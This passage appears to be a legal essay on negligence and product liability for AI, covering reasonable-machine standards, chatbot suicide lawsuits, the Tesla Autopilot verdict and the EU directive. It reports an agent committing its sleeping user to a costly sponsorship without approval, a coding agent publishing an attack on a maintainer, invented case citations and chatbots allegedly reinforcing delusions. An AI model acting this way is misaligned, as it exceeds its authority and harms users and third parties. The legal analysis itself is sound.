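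But the case for a gentler rule weakens as machines take over the driving, because it depends on there being human drivers to replace. With two computers on the road, making both ten times safer would cut deaths from 20 to 2, but there would be no human driver left to replace. Abbott also wants a stricter standard once machines have taken over.

### Holding people to the machine's standard

Once computers are safer than people and practical to use, Abbott would replace the reasonable person with the "reasonable computer", even when the defendant is human. A driver who hit a child would be liable if an automated car would have stopped in time, even if no human driver could have. Abbott argues that everyone is clumsy compared with a computer, and relies on *Vaughan v. Menlove* and on Holmes's "hasty and awkward" man, whom the law already holds to a standard he cannot meet.

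Abbott limits the rule so that it does not punish people for lacking technology they could not have used. The claimant would have to show that a computer could have done the task and that the defendant could practicably have used one. A person would not have to match a computer if none existed at the time, if she could not get one, if it was prohibitively expensive, or if there was an overriding reason to use a human, such as a regulation that required one. For example, if a completely safe car cost $1 million, nobody would be negligent for not buying it. Where the rule did apply, people could still drive, but they would pay for nearly every accident they caused, and their insurance premiums would rise. Abbott prefers this to a ban because some people value the freedom of driving themselves.

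People will often disagree about what counts as practicable. An office worker in a city with robotaxis could usually take one to work, but a plumber who keeps his tools in his van could not easily do so. A court might have to decide how much inconvenience or expense is enough for the plumber to still be judged by the human standard.

An easier change to the law would be to keep the reasonable person standard and say that a reasonable person lets the computer drive. Abbott tests this against a car that is ten times safer than a human driver in general but half as safe on ice. A woman driving herself with ordinary care hits a patch of black ice and crashes. If the court blames her for not using the computer, she is liable, even though the computer would have been the more dangerous driver on the ice. If the court compares her driving with the computer's, she is not liable as long as the computer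 would have crashed too. Abbott therefore wants courts to compare what the driver did with what the computer would have done at the moment of the accident.

But his preferred comparison fails with the white cars. Suppose a man who is texting while driving hits a white car that automated cars would probably have hit too. If the reasonable computer has fully replaced the reasonable person, the driver has met the standard of care. No court should accept that, so a human defendant would have to take at least the care expected of a careful person, and more where a machine would have done better.

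Conklin finds this part of the proposal more interesting than the rules for AI because it would push people to use the technology. He suggests that a doctor could be liable for not using AI to find a tumour on an X-ray, even if most doctors would have missed it. This would follow the reasoning of *Helling v. Carey*, the glaucoma case. Under Utah's more cautious draft law on clinical AI, declining to use AI would not by itself breach the standard of care.

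### When machines are compared with each other

Finally, Abbott would hold machines to the standard of other machines. If a self-driving Audi hit a child who ran into the road, a court could consider how quickly self-driving Volvos stop. He does not want to hold a machine to a higher standard than a person doing the same job, so he makes an exception where people do not yet have to match computers, for instance because the technology is too expensive. He expects the standard to become stricter as computers improve, but thinks that by then computers will cause so few accidents that the standard will mainly affect people.

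He leaves open whether the standard should be the industry's customary technology, its average or its safest. The choice can decide nearly every case. Suppose a tester gives each of five health chatbots the same description of a stroke a thousand times, and they fail to recommend an ambulance 1, 8, 9, 10 and 42 times. Only the worst chatbot is below standard if the standard is the average of 14 failures, but all except the safest are below it if the safest sets the standard.

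The outcome also depends on whether the court compares failure rates or single answers. Suppose a man had a stroke and received the safest chatbot's only bad answer. Each of the other four would very probably have told him to call an ambulance, so the answer fails when compared with theirs. But if the court compared rates, he would recover nothing, because the chatbot has the lowest failure rate of the five. Abbott's emphasis on the act suggests that the man should win. Developers would then have to pay for almost any rare error that their rivals do not share, however good their overall record.

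### Can an algorithm be reasonable?

Karni Chagal-Feferkorn, a legal scholar then at the University of Haifa, proposed a "reasonable algorithm" standard in her 2018 article *The Reasonable Algorithm*. She was concerned that the law could treat the same harm differently depending on whether a person or a program caused it. For example, a wrong diagnosis by a physician falls under different rules than the same diagnosis by a program, because courts have traditionally regarded programs as tools.

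The reasonableness standard would not apply to every program. *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?* (2019) distinguishes ordinary products from "thinking algorithms", which replace professional judgment on questions that have no clear right answer. It classifies a system by which purposes of product liability apply to it and which parts of a decision it takes over (observing, making sense of what it observes, deciding and acting), rather than by how autonomous it is. Thinking algorithms decide on probabilities, so it may become clear only in hindsight that a decision was harmful, and even then experts may disagree. No robot doctor could cure every patient, so a patient's death would not prove that its program was defective, just as a death under a human doctor's care would not prove that the doctor was careless.

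Chagal-Feferkorn compares algorithms with people more than with other algorithms. She argues that an algorithm that replaces professional judgment should generally face the reasonableness standard that applies to humans. In *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (2021), she adapts that standard to the differences between human and algorithmic decisions, aiming to promote safety and compensation without discouraging useful technology. A court taking this approach might expect a diagnostic program to check each of a patient's drugs against all the others, which few doctors could do from memory, but not to detect that the patient looks pale if it receives only typed text.

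She observes that earlier writers had mostly dismissed the idea of a reasonable machine. One objection is that a reasonable person weighs reasons, such as the danger to a child against the inconvenience of slowing down, while a program only calculates, so it may seem odd to call it reasonable. This objection is weak because the objective standard has never depended on what the defendant was thinking. Abbott describes the word "reasonable" as an anthropomorphism that helps people follow the comparison. He adds that a court can determine what a computer would have done more reliably than what an imaginary person would have, because computers are more predictable.

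A stronger objection is that testing other computers shows only how those computers behave, while negligence depends on how someone should behave. If every driving system passes cyclists too closely, testing them all will not show that they should leave more room. A court would need another basis for that judgment, such as a careful human driver or the Hand formula. Chagal-Feferkorn's standard largely avoids this problem because it starts from human reasonableness. Abbott's last step is more vulnerable, especially if courts choose the customary or average machine as the standard.

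### The Reasonable Agent Standard

In *Acting with AI* (June 2026), Yiheng Yao of Stanford University proposed a "Reasonable Agent Standard" for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks over many steps. The standard tests whether the developer built in four safeguards and does not compare one agent with another. The safeguards come from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of shared activity, in which people who act together must make their plans fit, respond to each other and know what they are doing together. Yao thinks users tend to trust AI agents as though the agents shared plans with them, but does not think the agents truly do.

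Yao gives the example of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organisers that he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao's first requirement is that an agent describe any high-risk act and get the user's approval before doing it. This covers acts that are irreversible, affect other people, involve significant money or have legal consequences, so the agent would have had to wait until Heyneman woke up.

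Second, the system must show how certain it is and where its information comes from. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), American lawyers filed a brief that cited judicial opinions ChatGPT had made up. Yao would partly blame the developer if the interface had presented those opinions as real, but would mainly blame the lawyers if it had clearly marked them as unverified.

Under the third requirement, an agent must periodically check that it is still pursuing the user's goals, especially during long tasks or when a conversation turns to a sensitive subject such as self-harm. The last requires the developer or deployer to keep tamper-evident records of instructions, actions and approvals. The firm most likely to be sued usually controls these records, so Yao would let courts treat missing or selective records as evidence against it.

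Under this standard, courts judge a system's architecture rather than its outputs. Yao argues that most judges and jurors lack the expertise in machine learning to decide whether an output was reasonable, but that examining the code, logs and interface can show whether the safeguards exist. Some of these safeguards already exist in part. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two coding agents, can ask for approval before they run certain commands or use the network. Yao also wants agents to ask before they make large payments or publish factual claims about people.

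Yao overstates how much expertise a jury needs to judge an output. Anyone can see that a request for meetings does not authorise a $31,000 sponsorship. Explaining why the agent made the mistake takes expertise, but the human standard doesn't require an explanation. It is also easier to show that a safeguard exists than that it works. Yao acknowledges that users may approve everything out of habit, that uncertainty warnings may overwhelm them, and that nobody has tested the proposal against court outcomes. The proposal requires only "proportionate" checks on an agent's goals, so courts would still have to decide how much checking is enough.

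The safeguards also protect users better than they protect strangers. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had not read the post before it went up. An approval step might have stopped it, but not if the operator was angry about the rejection. Yao does limit what a user can authorise in advance, and would not treat an instruction to reply autonomously as permission to invent damaging claims about someone.

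The four safeguards also would not guarantee a sound answer. A health chatbot could display its confidence and sources, keep perfect records and still tell a man with an embolism to stay at home. The standard is therefore more useful for judging how carefully a developer built an agent than for judging what the agent did. Its great advantage over Abbott's last step is that a court would not have to find other machines to compare the agent with.

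### Finding a fair comparison

A new kind of service may have no other machine to be compared with. When Utah let Doctronic's system renew prescriptions without a doctor, no other state allowed AI to do this, so a court would have struggled to find a second system. Having two systems is not much better, because each would be the other's only standard. The safer firm would never be negligent and its rival always would be, even if both were excellent or both were dangerous. Diamantis avoids this problem by including people in his benchmark.

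Even when comparable systems exist, the victim has to find out what they would have done. Anyone can question a public chatbot, but someone hit by a self-driving Audi would need Volvo's cooperation to test Volvo's software in a reconstruction of the crash. Abbott's confidence that computers are predictable is also more justified for driving software than for language models, which can give different answers to the same question. A fair test of a chatbot would repeat the question many times and include the earlier conversation, because a chatbot that has spent an hour reassuring a man about his symptoms may answer differently from one that has just heard about them.

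The fair comparison is with systems that were available on the day of the accident, because negligence law does not blame people for failing to use what nobody had yet invented. But developers update some systems monthly and a lawsuit can take years, so those versions may have been withdrawn by the time of the trial. Yao's records would help a court reconstruct what the defendant's agent did, but would not preserve the rival systems. A legislature could require developers to keep old versions for testing. If the safest system sets the standard, the law would also need a grace period. Otherwise a hospital could become negligent the day after a better product was released, before it had time to check whether the new software worked on its own patients.

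Shared faults are a more serious problem. Many AI products run on the same few base models, the large general models that other firms adapt. Suppose nine of ten health chatbots use one base model, which often fails to recognise a heart attack when a woman reports nausea and jaw pain instead of chest pain. If one of the nine tells her to rest, the other eight will probably give the same advice. Their eight answers should count for little more than one opinion, because they come from the same model. Base models trained by different companies may also share faults, because the companies use similar data and methods.

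Judging AI against other AI carries the danger that Judge Hand identified in *The T.J. Hooper*, that a whole industry may lag behind. The danger is worse with AI because tug owners at least made separate decisions about radios, whereas a fault in one base model can spread to thousands of products without any of their sellers deciding anything about it. The Hangzhou court that dismissed Liang's claim over an invented university campus came close to a reasonable-machine standard, since it required the provider to take measures to make its system as reliable as the market average. A system can meet that standard and still invent facts if most chatbots do.

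Comparison with other machines works worst where their abilities are uneven, as in Abbott's example of the white cars. While the law uses the reasonable person standard, the owner of a white car can recover damages if a careful driver would have avoided the collision. Once the law compares the machine with other machines instead, she may recover nothing if they all have trouble with white cars. She would lose protection just when Abbott expects the law to become stricter. He can reply that machines will cause few accidents by then, but the accidents that remain may be mostly of this kind, because developers will have fixed the faults that comparison with rival systems exposed.

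The simplest remedy is to require a machine to do at least as well as a careful person, and to use other machines only to raise the standard. If a Volvo would have stopped for the child, that is good evidence that Audi could have built a car that stopped too. If the Volvo would also have hit the child, that should not excuse Audi when a careful human driver would have stopped.

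## Product liability: judging the design instead of the act

In product liability, the main question about a design is usually whether the maker could have chosen a safer one at a reasonable cost. The court doesn't have to imagine what a careful person, a doctor or another AI system would have done.

The argument for judging AI this way starts with the developer's choice of design. A driver who runs a red light makes one mistake at one junction, but if a fleet's software misreads a certain kind of traffic light, every car may run every light of that kind, and only the company can fix the software. A chatbot's developer likewise makes a few training decisions that affect millions of conversations. Product liability also settles who pays, because it already applies to manufacturers and sellers, whereas supporters of the human standard mostly need a new statute. Abbott objects that this liability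 discourages firms from replacing people with safer machines.

*Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) presents AI as the latest of several technologies that have changed this area of law. In the nineteenth century, people hurt by a defective product could usually sue only the seller they had a contract with. New York's highest court ended that rule in response to the car in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), when it let a driver sue the manufacturer of a car he had bought from a dealer. The next change came with mass production, which left buyers unable to see or understand how products were made. In 1965 the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts made sellers liable for unreasonably dangerous defects no matter how careful they had been. An AI model fits this history well because one company trains it and millions of people use it.

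Sharkey also expects lawsuits to bring out information. Drug trials never reveal every side effect, and the threat of liability gives a manufacturer a reason to keep looking for them after its drug goes on sale. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that liability can also discourage testing, because a company that tests its model and records the dangers it finds creates evidence that plaintiffs can use, perhaps to win punitive damages. Makers of other dangerous products often test anyway because a regulator is watching them, but he thinks AI developers lack that pressure. Sharkey's argument is therefore stronger for the combination she proposes, in which regulators review dangerous AI before release and product liability applies afterwards, than for liability alone.

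### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test works well when something plainly goes wrong, such as a new car's steering locking on a straight road, but less well for trade-offs few people have thought about, such as how a car's frame should bend in a particular kind of collision.

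The risk-utility test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. Its most demanding version, in the 1998 Restatement (Third), requires the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk while keeping the product useful. Sharkey notes that this version has not spread widely, though most courts now weigh risks against benefits in some way. According to Mark Geistfeld's casebook, *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*, most courts have combined risk-utility analysis with the consumer expectations test, using it to work out how much safety consumers can fairly expect. Peck, writing about connected products in the Hastings Law Journal, predicts the alternative design requirement will not last long.

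A well-designed product can still be defective if its maker fails to warn people about a danger they would not notice for themselves.

### Applying the tests to a chatbot

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old California high school student, died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In their amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, they plead design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

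Under the consumer expectations test, a jury would ask what people expect of a chatbot when a teenager tells it he wants to die. Most people would probably expect it to urge him to get help and to refuse to assist him in harming himself. But they may have no settled view about what it should do if he raises the subject every night for a month. It could keep talking to him, end the conversation or alert a parent, and each would surprise some users.

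The risk-utility test requires more definite evidence, and the Raines may have found it in OpenAI's own product. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI already uses technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is right, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it had no way to stop a conversation. But blocking song lyrics is a different task, because they can be compared with a known text. A suicidal boy may say only that he is tired, and a novelist may write about suicide in detail.

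Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations involves someone in danger, and a filter catches 90% of these but wrongly interrupts 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would interrupt 900 people in danger and 9,990 who were not, or about eleven mistaken interruptions for each correct one. These mistakes do little harm if the interruption is a short message with the number of a crisis line. But if the filter ends the conversation, it may cut off people who have nobody else to talk to, and a jury would have to count that against the design.

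An expert witness could test such a filter more directly than most alternative designs, by running Adam's messages through the same model with the filter attached and seeing when it would first have intervened. She would need the version of the model he used and, to measure false alarms, a large sample of other people's conversations. OpenAI controls both. In California, under the jury instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, once the plaintiff proves that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In a state that follows the Restatement (Third), the Raines would have to prove the alternative design themselves. Even a perfect test would not show what Adam would have done after the filter intervened, so the parties would still dispute causation.

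A warning would be cheaper than a filter, but probably less useful to a boy in that state of mind. It might help parents more, since they could keep a child off the app. Courts often presume that people would have followed an adequate warning, because it is hard to prove what someone would have done. But under the Restatement (Third), a warning does not excuse a maker that could reasonably have removed the danger from the design.

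### Is a trained model designed?

Engineers choose the shape of a car's bumper, but an automated training process sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how a language model behaves. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks that asking a jury about "an alternative design" will sometimes confuse it. The question makes sense if the developer told the model to please its users and it then encouraged someone's delusions, but it makes less sense if the instructions were fine and the developer did too little testing to discover how the model would behave. The fault then lies in the testing, which negligence law examines directly.

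Sharkey has argued elsewhere that choices about training data, settings and testing can all support a product liability claim. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks juries would misjudge their importance. This problem seems manageable when a safer model exists, because a plaintiff does not have to say which model weights should have been different. For example, the same model after another month of safety training is an alternative design if somebody can show that it would have been safer and almost as useful.

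The best evidence that a safer design was feasible may be the developer's next model. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. Since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California has let plaintiffs use a maker's later improvements to prove a defect under strict liability, though not to prove negligence. Federal courts generally exclude such evidence for both purposes. A later model is still imperfect evidence, because it shows what the company could do when it built that model, and AI techniques that were routine by then may not have existed a few months earlier.

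Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger for cases in which people failed and the model did not. Suppose a monitoring system flags a user who is planning an attack, and the employees who should read the alert ignore it. The model may have no defect. Product liability is also limited to what a business sells or distributes. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on message boards, where it encourages a man's delusions about his brother until the man attacks him. The brother could sue for negligence but would have no product claim, because the developer had not distributed the model. Product liability also excludes models that thieves steal from a developer's servers, and probably those that a developer gives away with no commercial motive.

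### Product or service?

Before a court applies either test, it must decide whether the chatbot is a product. Courts excluded services from strict liability because services depend on a person's judgment, and they have been reluctant to apply it to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), people fell severely ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what to eat. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim, reasoning that the book's contents were thought and expression. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which earlier cases had treated as products, because pilots use charts much like a physical tool.

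Sharkey notes that an AI system has already put someone in hospital by misidentifying a mushroom, and thinks it absurd for the victim's rights to depend on whether the system resembles a chart or a book. She would ask whether the maker mass-produces the system and exposes many people to its dangers. By that test, ChatGPT is a product, because every user starts with the same software. A model that a supplier trains on one law firm's documents to imitate its style is closer to a service.

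In 2023, a California state judge took the opposite view of social media, declining to treat platforms as products because users experience them differently even when the same algorithm runs them. Users also experience chatbots differently, but that is a weak reason for refusing to call chatbots products. Patients react differently to the same drug, and courts still treat drugs as products.

The leading decision on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. He became attached to a character based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*, and killed himself in February 2024, moments after the character urged him to come home to it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants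 asked the court to dismiss the suit before any evidence had come in, so the court assumed her allegations were true.

On 21 May 2025, the court held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. She had complained that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. The court relied partly on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a Florida judge treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product after it allegedly distracted a driver who then hit a pedestrian. The court also let the failure-to-warn claim proceed and declined at that stage to hold that the characters' words were protected speech.

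The court's line between an app and its ideas is clear for an age check but hard to apply to the model itself, because some of the model's design choices consist of words. Examples include a character's stammering and a romantic character's continuing the romance when a child starts talking about death. One workable test would be whether the proposed change restricts a subject or changes how the app responds to signs of danger. Ending romantic role play with a child would then be a design choice, whatever the character was saying at the time.

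In July 2025, the court refused to let the defendants appeal immediately (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). The case had reportedly settled by January 2026, so no jury will decide whether the design was defective. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. It also considers the opposite outcome, in which plaintiffs' lawyers "overrun and extinguish" the AI industry.

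### The suits against OpenAI

Judges in the suits against OpenAI have so far ruled mainly on where the cases should proceed. On 3 February 2026 a judge in San Francisco coordinated twelve of them, including the Raines', under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Despite the name, coordination does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. The 2023 social media ruling does not bind the San Francisco judge, because it came from another California trial judge. But that ruling let the negligence claims go ahead after rejecting the product claims, so the Raines were wise to plead both.

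One of the twelve suits concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself in August 2025. The suit alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The son's estate is also suing, in federal court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause that case, finding that the state proceedings would not resolve all its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

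The consumer expectations test fits Adams's case poorly because she was not the consumer. A man who wants a chatbot to agree with him gets what he expects when it does, even if someone else is in danger. Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 decision in which a court rejected a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer after someone made its product into a bomb. The claim failed because the victims could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. The risk-utility test avoids this problem as long as the court counts harm to everyone.

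### A jury verdict on a design

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with its driver assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it with his foot on the accelerator. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

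In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it was not intended for and did too little to make them watch the road. Tesla blamed the driver, McGee. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla liable for a defective design and a failure to warn, and assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to McGee. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

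If the jury had judged only the driving, it might have blamed only McGee, whose foot was on the accelerator. Judging the design let it consider what Tesla could have done years earlier about drivers who stop paying attention. Tesla could also have programmed Autopilot to switch on only on suitable roads, a safer alternative the jury could understand without knowing how a neural network steers.

### Negligence under another name?

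Critics say design-defect law is negligence under a different name, and for the risk-utility test this is largely true. In the earlier Hand formula example, the developer is negligent if it leaves the filter out of the health chatbot, and the chatbot is defective for the same reason. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California court held that if the design of a Chevrolet Blazer was not defective, General Motors could not have been negligent in designing it.

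Product liability still differs from negligence in some practical ways. A clinic that checks a health chatbot carefully before selling it to patients has not been negligent, but in many states product liability also covers sellers, so a patient could claim from the clinic if the developer had gone bankrupt. In California, the reversed burden of proof and the rule about later improvements also help the plaintiff. A jury can also find a design defective without deciding which engineer or manager was careless.

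The largest difference concerns malfunctions, meaning departures from the intended design, where liability really is strict. In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026), Geistfeld warns that this rule could penalise AI developers for adding safety measures. Designers intend an airbag to inflate when its sensors register certain forces. If it does so and a passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned. AI developers, however, usually specify the result they want, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Every crash or harmful answer then counts as a malfunction because it departs from what the developer intended, a burden Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax".

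Suppose a chatbot with no filter contributes to 100 injuries a year, and the victims can prove a defective design in only 5 cases. Adding a filter cuts injuries to 20, but each of those now counts as a malfunction of the filter. The developer therefore pays for 20 injuries instead of 5, even though the filter prevented 80.

Geistfeld would return to what he takes to be the original meaning of the 1965 rule. A court would ask whether the safety measure performed more dangerously than consumers expect, and adequately warned consumers do not expect perfection. This removes the tax, but it relies heavily on warnings, which bystanders like Suzanne Adams never see. Developers might also reduce the problem by specifying a filter that catches 95% of dangerous messages instead of all of them, so that a single miss would be consistent with the specification.

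### Europe's new directive

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 replaces its 1985 rules on product liability and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software, including AI, as a product, whether installed or used over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer expectations test, but it protects bystanders better because it is not limited to the buyer's expectations. If a product can keep learning after sale, a court must also consider how that ability affects it. A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that probably did not exist when it released the product, unless the defect came from software or updates under its control, or from its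 failure to provide a safety update. Compensation covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury.

The rules on evidence would help a European family in the Raines' position the most. If they presented enough facts to make their claim plausible, a court could order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. The court would presume that the product was defective if the developer refused, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, the family would have to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, was likely. The developer could rebut any of these presumptions.

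In most cases a developer can avoid liability under the directive by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products. Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so the publisher of a mushroom e-book would not be liable for its contents. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong answer about a mushroom is information or a software failure. Chatbots already on the market stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification counts as a new release, so the new rules will soon cover any model that its developer retrains often.

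The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove fault and causation in ordinary claims over AI. In February 2025 it announced it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Someone who loses only money because of an AI system's mistake, or suffers discrimination, must therefore rely mostly on national law.

### American bills and the Law Institute

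A New Jersey bill, A5607, would expressly subject chatbots to product liability claims and set rules on their content and data privacy. Legislators introduced it on 5 October 2026. An Assembly committee reported it favourably two weeks later and sent it to the Appropriations Committee, according to *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, by the privacy group EPIC. The bill's supporters say it is based on a model bill that EPIC helped to write.

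Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the federal AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn and breach of express warranty, and stop companies from using their terms of service to escape liability. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, and Congress has not passed it. Either bill would settle most of the dispute over whether AI is a product or a service, but courts would still have to decide what a safer chatbot looks like and how far they can regulate its words without violating the First Amendment.

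Judges may get more guidance from the American Law Institute, which announced a project on *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* in 2024. The project covers bodily injury and property damage. Advisers met to discuss a draft on 26 June 2026 (American Law Institute, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*). Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026) lists whether AI is a product or a service among the questions the project is considering.

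Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan, the two reporters who draft the project's text, propose different rules in their own articles. Geistfeld would restore strict liability for malfunctions. Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main standard but add a malfunction rule. Under that rule, a victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or plainly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect. The two approaches would often lead to the same result, but under Ramakrishnan's a developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had taken reasonable care, whereas under Geistfeld's it would have to show that the model had performed as safely as consumers expected.

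## What people mean by reasonable, and how they judge machines

In many American trials, juries will apply whatever rule the American Law Institute recommends, and judges tell them little about what "reasonable" means. If jurors take the word to mean "average", a developer whose system performs as well as an ordinary person will usually win, even if no legislature adopts an average-person standard. The same developer will often lose if jurors take it to mean "ideal". Jurors who take it to mean "worth the cost" already apply something like the Hand formula. Researchers have tested all three readings, mostly on cases with human defendants.

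### Between the average and the ideal

Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, asked people online to give figures for everyday and legal quantities. Some gave the average amount, some the ideal and others the reasonable. For the delay before a criminal trial, the mean answers were 17 weeks for the average, 10 for the legally reasonable and 7 for the ideal. For the time allowed to return a product, the means were 4, 5 and 6 weeks, in the same order. The reasonable figure fell between the other two whether the ideal was higher or lower than the average.

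In one experiment, 48 people said what figure would be reasonable for each of twenty everyday quantities, such as the calories a person eats in a day. Tobia compared their answers with the average and ideal figures that participants in an earlier study had given. Seventeen of the twenty reasonable figures fell between the average and the ideal. Together, the average and the ideal explained 98% of the variation across the quantities, while either one alone explained less than 90%. The pattern held when another 59 people judged the same quantities while imagining that they were on a jury. Tobia concludes that reasonableness is a hybrid that depends partly on what people do and partly on what they should do.

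But a group's mean may not show how its members think. If 30% of people had answered the trial question with the average of 17 weeks and 70% with the ideal of 7, the mean would also be 10, even though nobody blended the two. Jurors divided this way would argue about what the question meant, while jurors who all blended the two would argue about where to draw the line.

*The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version, with 2,351 people in ten countries and thirty-three quantities. In nine of the ten countries, the reasonable figure fell between the average and the ideal, or equalled one of them, for at least 85% of the questions. The study compared medians, so a divided group is a less likely explanation for this pattern, though still a possible one. The figures varied widely between countries. Germans put the average trial delay at 20 weeks,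 the reasonable delay at 6 and the ideal at 4, while Lithuanians said 5, 4 and 3. A group of 53 Polish legal experts showed the same pattern as laypeople.

Counting ties as successes favours the theory. Without ties, the reasonable figure was strictly in the middle for more than half the questions in eight countries and just under half in Lithuania. India was the exception, at 30% of the questions with ties and none without. Indian participants also gave a higher figure for the ideal share of schoolchildren who are bullied than for the average share, which suggests some misunderstood the questions.

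Suppose jurors think that the average driver stays one second behind the car in front and that the ideal gap is three seconds. If they judge as these participants did, they might regard two seconds as reasonable. A self-driving car that kept a gap of a second and a half would then be more careful than the average driver and still negligent. This standard is closer to Koopman's attentive driver than to the average driver, but it does not demand perfection. A careless public also lowers the standard, because jurors blend their ideal with what they believe people do.

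### A word of approval

Baumgartner and Kneer (2023), in *The meaning of ‘reasonable’*, disagree with the hybrid account. They studied how people use the word on Reddit, using the fact that writers tend to join adjectives of similar tone, as in "cruel and manipulative". They trained a computer model on 6,000 comments to sort adjectives into three classes. Descriptive words, such as "wooden", carry no judgment, while evaluative words, such as "honest", carry one as part of their meaning. Value-associated words fall in between. "Rainy", for example, often suggests something bad, but a farmer in a drought would welcome rain. The model classified about 91% of test comments correctly.

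Baumgartner and Kneer's study classed 53% of the uses of "reasonable" as evaluative, 30% as value-associated and 17% as descriptive. They argue that a hybrid word should behave like "rainy", so they take the result to favour the view that "reasonable" describes how people should act. They acknowledge that this depends on their definition of a hybrid. "Generous" is one of their evaluative words. Calling a gift generous praises it, but how large a gift must be to count as generous depends on what people usually give. "Reasonable" could work the same way, which would make their result compatible with Tobia's.

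Their figures for "unreasonable" also complicate the argument. The model classed 79% of its uses as value-associated, which makes the word a hybrid by their test. In a negligence case, the claimant has to show that the defendant acted unreasonably.

The study matters more for jury instructions. Those in Texas and Illinois use the phrase "ordinary care", and New York's use "a person of ordinary prudence". The model classed 84% of the uses of "ordinary" and 74% of the uses of "prudent" as descriptive. A jury told to look for ordinary care may therefore give more weight to what drivers or developers usually do than a jury told to look for reasonable care. However, the Reddit users were not deciding lawsuits and had not been given instructions.

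### How much cost matters

Economists' definition of reasonableness in terms of efficiency has limited support even among lawyers. Tobia and colleagues cite a survey of more than 600 American law professors, in which 84% thought judgments of reasonableness should draw on what is ordinary or customary, 70% on what is good, and only 40% on what is efficient.

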